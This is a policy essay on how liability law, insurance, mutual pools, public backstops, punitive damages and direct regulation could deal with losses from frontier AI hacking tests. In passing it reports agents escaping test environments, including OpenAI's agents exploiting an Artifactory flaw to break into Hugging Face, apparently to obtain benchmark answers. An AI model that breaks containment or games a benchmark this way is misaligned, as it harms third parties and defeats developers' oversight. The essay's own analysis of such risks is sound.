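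If a developer loses its cover by breaking the policy's terms, the victim can go unpaid despite having had no say in how the test was run. British law often requires motor insurers to pay an injured person even if the driver broke the policy's terms. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver. An AI policy could work the same way, which would matter most when the policyholder was a small test contractor.

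### Why insurers might prevent accidents

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government. Their condensed article for the Cato Institute gives two reasons why insurers want careful customers. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can charge less and win business from its rivals. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss.

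Insurers can also encourage precautions that benefit other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing cars that don't have one, so drivers buy fewer than they should. Insurers often give a 20% discount for fitting one.

A shared insurer could have helped with Irregular's test environment, which four developers used. Suppose a thorough inspection cost $200,000 and saved each developer $100,000 on average. None of them would have paid for it alone, but an insurer that covered all four would have saved $400,000 by spending $200,000.

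Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic non-product accidents. If a product injures customers, others may stop buying it, so the developer has a reason to improve it even without an insurer. The third parties in a hacking test can't take their business elsewhere. Developers also have less reason to pay for safety research if their competitors can copy the results.

His other reasons concern rare disasters. People tend to ignore very unlikely events, and the founders of technology companies are often overconfident. Managers may also expect to leave their jobs before a rare accident happens. Insurers are more used to thinking about such events, partly because the law requires it. In the EU, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving all reasonably foreseeable risks over the next year.

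An insurer also takes more care when it could lose a lot on one customer. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. With many small policies, an insurer can wait to learn from claims whether its prices are right, but a catastrophe would cost it too much to learn that way.

Research on pollution gives some support to the idea that insurance improves safety. Trout cites studies in which insurance seems to have reduced serious accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, insurance sometimes seems to have made things worse or helped only a little.

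The evidence from car insurance is mixed too. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still. But another study he cites found strong evidence of moral hazard. Together, the studies suggest that insurance can make people less careful if insurers don't monitor them and more careful if they do.

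The known losses at Hugging Face were far below $100 million, so Trout's argument is weaker for accidents like the July attack than for the disasters he has in mind. But an insurer worried about a disaster would demand isolation and live monitoring, which would also prevent many smaller break-ins.

Trout's job at an AI insurance company gives him an interest in this debate, though he says the company did not fund his article and that he finished the research before he joined. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the work.

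### The record of cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would find out which safeguards worked and reward companies for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, say this did not happen. They argue that cyber insurance has helped companies pay for hacks and avoid liability, but has done little to make their computers more secure.

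The first problem was that cyber insurers had poor data on losses. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other incidents secret, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Congress did not pass a broad law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

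Insurers typically send companies questionnaires with dozens of questions about their security, but the answers can leave out important details. A company might truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and forget that some old accounts don't have it. Because insurers can't measure security well, they mostly base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security may therefore pay the same premium as before.

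An insurer's questionnaire would have worked badly for Anthropic's tests. If asked whether the machines were offline, Anthropic would have answered yes, because it wrongly believed they were.

The third was **lawyers' control of incident reports**. After a breach, insurers often supply lawyers to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff say those lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might use it in court. The insurer then can't learn which safeguards work, even from its own claims.

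An insurer can save a lot of money by reducing the legal expenses that follow a breach, even if it doesn't prevent any breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which found that an average breach cost $1.07 million in legal expenses, $990,000 for detection and forensic work, and $170,000 for notices. Legal expenses made up almost half of the total for those three items. If an insurer's lawyers halved the legal expenses, it would save $535,000 on an average breach.

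AI testing could make the problem worse, because victims often don't know that anyone has broken in. A liability insurer worried about its costs might have advised Anthropic not to search its records in July.

### Trout's reading of the same record

Trout (2026), replying to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees with them about the lawyers and adds that some have stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings even with the hacked company. He proposes mandatory disclosure and clearer liability, with strict liability for catastrophes, so that insurers gain less by hiding evidence.

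Trout thinks insurers are getting better at measuring security. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, and they agree on requiring some safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, but companies might have adopted it anyway as attacks became more common. Comparing similar companies with and without insurance would give better evidence of insurers' influence than the general spread of multi-factor authentication does.

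Trout also points out that cyber insurers have mostly set premiums high enough to cover claims. They usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, a share called the loss ratio. In 2017 the average loss ratio was only 32.4%, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks together cost insurers about $3 billion. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and then returned to their earlier level. But Schwarcz and Wolff say that ransomware claims had already surged in 2019, before the pandemic.

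A good loss ratio is weak evidence that insurance makes anyone safer. If attacks doubled, and damage and premiums doubled with them, the ratio would stay the same. Trout accepts that these figures are little evidence that insurers price each customer's risk correctly, and that insurers also protected themselves by excluding some of the worst losses.

His better argument is that even crude pricing can discourage a company from too much risky activity. At the $70 a run calculated earlier, a developer would pay $3.5 million for 50,000 hacking tests and $7 million for 100,000. This works only if the premium depends on the number of tests. A premium based on revenue, as in much of cyber insurance, wouldn't rise if the developer doubled its testing.

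Hui, Hui and Yue (2019) found in *Cyber Insurance and Risk Management* that insurance leads a company to do less to prevent accidents but more to limit the damage afterwards. If insurance has the same effect on AI testing, the extra effort after an accident would do little to help a third party whose data an agent had already copied.

### Seeing inside a laboratory

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers have the expertise to assess complex AI systems. Trout replies that it is fairly cheap to attack an AI system deliberately and see what goes wrong, which nobody can do with a nuclear power station. Insurers already run simulations, which the Hindustan Times report describes as a de facto audit.

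For AI tests, Trout seems right about containment and too optimistic about the models. A competent network engineer could have found the internet connection in Irregular's environment without understanding why models behave as they do. Predicting whether a new model will find an unknown flaw in Artifactory is much harder, and OpenAI's engineers failed to predict it.

An experiment could help settle this. Developers could hide faults in some of their test networks and let insurers' auditors look for them. If the auditors missed most of the faults, Schwarcz and Wolff would have a strong case. If the auditors found most of the faults, the next step would be to check whether the laboratories they rated highly had fewer escapes and near misses.

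### Competing by asking for less

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to make insurers look for cheap precautions, but Schwarcz and Wolff expect it to make insurers ask fewer questions, because brokers and customers prefer a quick assessment and can go to another insurer to get one. Abraham and Schwarcz add that an insurer may not benefit from making a customer safer, since a rival can then offer that customer a lower premium.

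Evidence from cyber insurance mostly supports those who doubt that insurance makes testing safer. In *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, Schneier quotes research that found a race to the bottom in risk assessment, with competition keeping security procedures out of contracts. Abraham and Schwarcz warned in *Courting Disaster* (2021) that competition was also making it harder for cyber insurers to protect themselves with low coverage limits. Marsh, a broker, advises clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI, and a broker could respond the same way to an unpopular monitoring condition.

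Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers can profit from higher risk because it increases demand for cover. When insurers pay ransoms, for example, they help hackers fund more attacks. Other scholars dispute the general argument. The ransom example also does not fit AI tests, because the agents in the 2026 incidents did not choose victims based on whether they were insured.

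Trout accepts that competition can weaken precautions. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). He says even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. But he also warns that, under negligence law, a single insurer covering every developer might avoid claims by keeping the whole industry's precautions modest, because courts often judge a company's care by what its competitors do.

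If cyber insurers kept requiring multi-factor authentication when premiums fell after 2021, competition may be less harmful than Schwarcz and Wolff think. In AI testing, competition could be harmful if a developer that one insurer turns down can buy the same cover from another without changing its tests.

### Disciplining a few very large customers

Insurers can study a few large developers more closely than they could study thousands of small businesses. But large developers can do without insurance. The Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re's policy for AI errors pays at most $50 million, which is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's cash, so Anthropic would be very unlikely to redesign a test programme to keep that policy.

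A developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns. Trout says Google and Microsoft already do this. He objects that a captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent and that it does nothing about problems the industry shares.

An insurer could still embarrass a developer by refusing cover. Insurers sell AI policies partly because a policy can reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public, so losing cover after a failed audit could cost them far more than the policy would ever have paid out.

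Directors' and officers' cover might have more influence, because it protects executives' own money. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would give executives a reason to fix such problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them in writing. It would work better if executives lost their cover for ignoring a report and kept it if they acted promptly.

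The most useful evidence would be a case in which a developer delayed or changed a test because its insurer insisted. No such case seems to be public. If developers bought large policies but kept testing in the same way, the sceptics would be right about those developers, however detailed the audits were.

Insurers would probably have more influence over test contractors than over developers. Irregular has far less money than the developers it works for, and those developers could refuse to hire a contractor without insurance. An insurer could then require an outside check of every test network before any agent runs on it. Such a check would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, but it could have prevented break-ins at all four developers that used Irregular.

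## Losses larger than a developer or its insurers can pay

A company is **judgment-proof** when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award against it. Suppose a developer's hacking tests carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, such as agents disabling much of a country's power grid. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the developer is worth $200 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year, and the threat of being sued gives it no financial reason to prevent the other 80%.

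That gap reduces the developer's incentive to spend on safety. Suppose stronger containment costs $15 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster. It would prevent $50 million of expected damage, far more than it costs. But it would cut a strictly liable developer's own expected loss only from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer would spend $15 million to save $10 million.

Negligence law works better than strict liability in this example. If courts treated the containment as reasonable care, a developer that bought it would owe nothing after an accident, so it would spend $15 million to avoid an expected $20 million in liability. Shavell described this advantage of negligence in 1986. The advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness, and it disappears once the necessary precautions cost more than $20 million.

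The threat of liability stops growing once the harm exceeds anything a developer could pay. The developer in the example loses the same $200 billion whether its agents do $300 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so liability gives it no reason to keep the smaller disaster from becoming the larger one. Weil makes the stronger claim that liability stops deterring a developer once the harm passes that limit.

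### What the developers could pay

In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that he thinks insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but Anthropic and OpenAI might have gone bankrupt unless investors gave them more money.

Anthropic has become much richer since then. The $131.7 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June would pay a $20 billion judgment six times over. But it would cover only about 13% of a $1 trillion loss, and victims would have to compete with other creditors for it. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has committed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims would normally rank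 equally with its other unsecured creditors, who could include the cloud companies.

Anthropic's expected stock market value is larger still, at about $2 trillion according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. On paper, the company could absorb a $1 trillion loss. But that value depends on future profits. If the same disaster drove customers away or led the government to shut the company down, those profits could disappear, and victims could not collect the lost value.

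Where the money goes matters less for deterrence. Shareholders who could lose $2 trillion have a strong reason to avoid the disaster even if the victims receive very little of it. This supports Trout's conclusion that judgment-proofness is not the main thing distorting the industry's incentives. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfidence, and the temptation to let competitors pay for safety research.

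He may well be right about the largest developers. But a small developer or test contractor is more likely to be unable to pay a judgment, and its victims would then go unpaid whatever its managers' motives.

### What the insurers could pay

Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Munich Re's limit is $50 million.

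In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*. Allen was still using that figure in September 2026, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. The cover is about a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement.

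OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside for claims some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. A separate fund might stop the company from spending that money on something else, but it would not increase the total OpenAI could pay, because the money was already OpenAI's.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (the Hindustan Times carried the story). Airlines and nuclear operators can buy more. Trout found that their policies, the largest in property and casualty insurance, run to a few billion dollars each, and that a company with several of them has at most $20 billion of cover. He estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1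 trillion of spare capital.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's AI policy | $50 million | 0.005% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | $300 million | 0.03% |
| The most one company can insure, on Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 13% |
| Spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 110% |

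Insurers could not put the whole $1.1 trillion towards an AI disaster, because the same capital stands behind the country's homes, cars and businesses.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic may also be unable to buy some AI liability cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Anthropic's warning seems realistic given the figures above, although companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

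Even existing insurance might not pay out after a disaster. Trout considers it almost certain that current policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failure. The last exclusion would apply to the power grid disaster in the example.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance from the time they start using a model internally, and perhaps earlier. The early start matters for tests because a requirement that began at release would never have applied to OpenAI's internal research model.

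Compulsory insurance would help most when the company is small. If a contractor worth $450 million, Irregular's reported valuation in 2025, had to carry $500 million of cover, the most its victims could collect would more than double, to $950 million. For the developer worth $200 billion, a $20 billion policy would raise the maximum to only $220 billion. Liability and insurance would then leave 78% of the risk uncovered, instead of 80%.

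Trout reports that Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after a developer has used up its own assets. This would limit moral hazard because all of the developer's own money would stay at risk. Such a policy would not help a victim like Hugging Face, because OpenAI could easily pay for its losses and the victim's difficulty is proving liability.

The strongest objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers may not sell it. If the law required $20 billion of cover and no insurer offered that much, it would in effect ban frontier testing. Trout calls stopping AI development because developers can't get insurance a "pyrrhic victory".

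Legislators could require only the cover that insurers already sell and raise the amount as the market grew. That would be sensible for contractors but would achieve little with a company like Anthropic, which in June held enough money to pay a $50 million claim more than 2,600 times. Car insurance is the best-known compulsory cover, and Allen notes that Massachusetts first required it in 1927. It is a poor guide here because most car accidents cost little compared with what insurers can pay, so low limits are enough.

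### A mandate for catastrophes only

Trout proposes to address the shortage by requiring only frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, and the insurer could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

He contrasts this with a broad mandate that requires limits of around $100 million and covers many companies and everyday harms. Several insurers would compete to sell that cover, but most would wait for claims instead of studying the risk first.

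Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6% to 10% of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Much beyond $500 million, he expects nobody to sell it. The government would then have two ways of creating the missing cover:

- **A mutual.** The developers would set up an insurer that they owned together. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to inspect one another's tests.
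- **A joint underwriting association.** The government would make existing insurers share the risk. Trout expects this to cost developers more and to prevent fewer accidents, so he would use it mainly as a threat to make them form a mutual.

The mandate would not accept an insurer that a developer owns and that covers only that developer (a **pure captive**). Otherwise, the richest developers would insure themselves, and smaller ones would have nobody to share a mutual with. A pure captive would also leave victims relying on the developer's own money. A mutual is technically a captive too, but its members own it jointly, so each loses money when another has an accident.

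The mandated $2 billion of insurance would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss, so a critic could argue that it barely makes developers less judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe). Trout's own thought experiment supports this objection, because if holding $80 billion in cash would not change how Altman or Musk behaved, it is hard to see why a $2 billion policy would.

Trout would answer that the cash requirement changes nothing because nobody attaches conditions to it. The mutual would employ people to look for catastrophic risks, and it could refuse to cover a badly contained test. That is a good reason to want the mutual if insurers actually make developers safer, but victims would still go unpaid for almost all of the $1 trillion.

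### Sharing one developer's loss across the industry

The American nuclear industry has a larger pool of money for accidents than any mutual could easily build. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large power station must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, these contributions can add up to roughly $15 billion.

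The Act caps the operators' liability at the sum of the two layers. Allen describes the federal government as backing both, but for power stations the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims and does not commit any particular sum of public money.

The operators have never had to use the shared layer, even after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for which insurers paid about $71 million. Japanese law did not cap the liability of the company that ran the Fukushima plant, but the company couldn't pay for the damage from the 2011 accident. The government had to finance compensation that has since passed ¥10 trillion, well over $60 billion.

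*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, sketches a similar arrangement for AI. According to Allen, it would combine about $500 million of private insurance with an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also takes Price-Anderson as its model.

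Copying the nuclear industry's liability cap would be a mistake for a rich industry, because it would shield developers from losses they could pay. Suppose six developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, and one worth $200 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster. It would owe about $3.3 billion to the pool and $500 million in its own layer. Without the cap, it could lose the full $200 billion. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 10,000 a year, the cap would cut the developer's expected annual loss from $20 million to about $380,000.

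Trout and colleagues also describe a residual liability scheme, which avoids this. The developer at fault would pay until it went bankrupt, and the rest of the industry would then owe whatever remained. In the example, its rivals would owe up to $800 billion. They probably couldn't pay all of that either, but they would have a very strong interest in how carefully the developer ran its tests.

Developers held liable for losses that a rival and its insurers could not pay would object that they had no power to prevent the accident. Nuclear operators dealt with this problem after Three Mile Island by setting up an institute that inspects their plants. AI developers would find that harder because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Inspectors from a mutual insurer could work under confidentiality rules, as outside auditors do now. Without some right to inspect, this residual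 liability would do little to prevent a disaster, though it would still spread the cost.

### A public backstop

Under a public backstop, the government promises to pay losses above a set amount. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and Britain created Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombings drove commercial reinsurers away. Neither would pay for damage by an AI agent that escaped from a test, because both cover only acts of terrorism.

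The Washington think tank FDD (2026) supports a similar programme for cyber losses. It notes that American cyber insurers received only about $3 billion in claims in 2023, whereas the White House had estimated the annual cost of malicious cyber activity at $57 billion to $109 billion as early as 2016. It says part of the gap exists because one attack can hit many policyholders at once. A backstop would probably close only some of the gap, because the White House estimate included losses that cyber policies rarely cover, such as stolen trade secrets.

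In an earlier memo, FDD (2025) claimed that such a programme could cost taxpayers almost nothing if the government recovered its payments afterwards. A levy on future insurance customers could recover $10 billion, but it would be far less likely to recover $1 trillion, which is about what American property and casualty insurers collect in premiums each year.

The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard. Allen reports that Trout and colleagues regard the terrorism programme as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has made insured businesses less careful. Allen would have public money pay only after the industry's own, so that developers and insurers bear large losses before taxpayers bear any.

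The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special help. They argued in May 2026 that fears about its insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because ordinary policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is likely to follow. Allen replies that if they are right, his backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But a free guarantee can do harm even without paying out, because it can make a developer less careful.

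The government could charge for the guarantee. Trout suggests risk-based premiums for disasters that no private insurer will cover. In the example, a charge of $80 million a year would make the developer face the whole $100 million of expected loss, even though nobody had set aside $1 trillion. If stronger containment halved the risk, the charge would fall to $40 million, and the developer would buy the containment.

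Somebody would have to estimate the risk first. Trout and colleagues mention the suggestion of selling catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand gives a rough market estimate of how likely the disaster is. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes adapting the terrorism programme's yearly collection of data from insurers. Both would be better than a guess, but investors and insurers have no more experience of AI disasters than the government has.

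The law would also have to define the disaster. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion because the policies excluded acts of war, and they settled only in January 2024. To avoid a repeat, Allen wants Congress to specify in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. He has in mind a fault in a widely used model that harms thousands of businesses at once. A definition written for that case might leave out a disaster that began in one developer's test, before anyone else had used the model.

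### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks after smaller accidents, while they still have the money. Courts would add punitive damages to an ordinary award, scaled to the uninsurable risk the developer took. He accepts that this risk may have been small in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents' actions seemed aimed only at getting the benchmark answers.

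Suppose the developer in the example also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $5 million incident like the one at Hugging Face, and that it always has to pay for one. To make up for the missing $80 million of expected loss, the court would need to award $8 billion ($80 million divided by 1/100). A developer worth $200 billion could pay that. It would then face the full expected cost of its tests without ever owing $1 trillion.

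The punitive award would be 1,600 times the $5 million compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million that Utah's courts had made against an insurer for mishandling a claim, on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $45 million here. At a 1 in 100 chance, that adds $450,000 to the developer's expected loss, or about 0.6% of the shortfall.

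Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. Hugging Face might argue that the agents could have ruined a company for which Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion, but it would have to persuade the court that this was likely. In 2007 the Supreme Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and most victims of a $1 trillion disaster would be outside it.

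California law also limits punitive damages to cases where the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. A company is liable for them only if its leaders took part in the misconduct or approved it. Ordinary carelessness in running a test would not be enough.

A legislature could replace punitive damages with a statutory charge for dangerous near misses. The money could go to a public fund, which seems fairer than giving Hugging Face $8 billion for a $5 million loss. The constitutional ban on excessive fines might still limit the size of the charge.

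Under either version, the award would depend on uncertain estimates. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $800 million instead of $8 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two. Developers would also have even more reason than under strict liability not to look for small incidents, since each one they found could cost them $8 billion.

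### Proposals before legislators

None of the federal bills that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described in September would require developers to carry insurance, judging by its descriptions. The Rhode Island and New York bills that Weil supports would change who is liable, and he wants insurance requirements to back them up. The Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have asked for a federal liability backstop, but no bill to create one for AI seems to be pending. Congress will have a chance to create one when it considers renewing the terrorism programme, which expires in 2027. FDD notes that legislators could set up a cyber programme when they renew it.

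In 2020 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of its AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. Allen sees no momentum behind proposals to revive European AI liability rules.

Britain already has compulsory insurance for one kind of AI, self-driving cars. Since 2021, motor insurers have had to pay people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, even if no one was careless. No comparable requirement for AI testing appears to be pending there. China has gone further towards public support than the other jurisdictions. In March 2026, four government bodies called for a national risk reserve to back insurance in priority industries including AI, although Allen describes the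 reserve's purpose as speeding up adoption.

### The case for direct regulation

All of these remedies use money to influence developers or compensate victims, which works less well when losses are this large. Bloomberg Law observes that insurance might become largely irrelevant if AI did harm on a civilisational scale. A regulator can still order a company to stop a dangerous test, even if the company could never pay for the damage.

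Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation works better than liability when the people causing harm can't pay for it or are unlikely to be sued, and that liability works better when they know much more about the risk than the government does. Both sets of conditions apply to frontier AI testing. A developer and its insurers couldn't pay for a $1 trillion loss, and several victims in 2026 did not know that an agent had broken in, but developers also know far more about their models than any official does.

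Two proposals would give American officials some power to intervene. The Frontier Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Anthropic has privately offered legislators its own draft bill. Under that draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

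The Frontier Act seems better suited to tests than Anthropic's draft, because it covers development. Under Anthropic's draft, as reported, it is unclear whether running a model in an internal test counts as "use". The draft's list of risks includes cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls, but officials would have had to foresee more than $1 billion of damage before stopping OpenAI's July tests.

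Allen objects to relying on statutes because Congress tends to pass them too late or not at all. He points out that insurers' requirements shaped companies' cybersecurity for decades while Congress debated. Trout adds that a government agency would have as much trouble as an insurer judging the risk of a new model.

That objection is stronger against some rules than others. An official who has to decide whether a particular model poses an imminent catastrophic risk needs expertise that the government may not have. But officials could require hacking agents with reduced safeguards to run on machines with no route to the internet without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Inspectors would still need to check the machines, because a developer can mistakenly believe they are offline, as Anthropic did.
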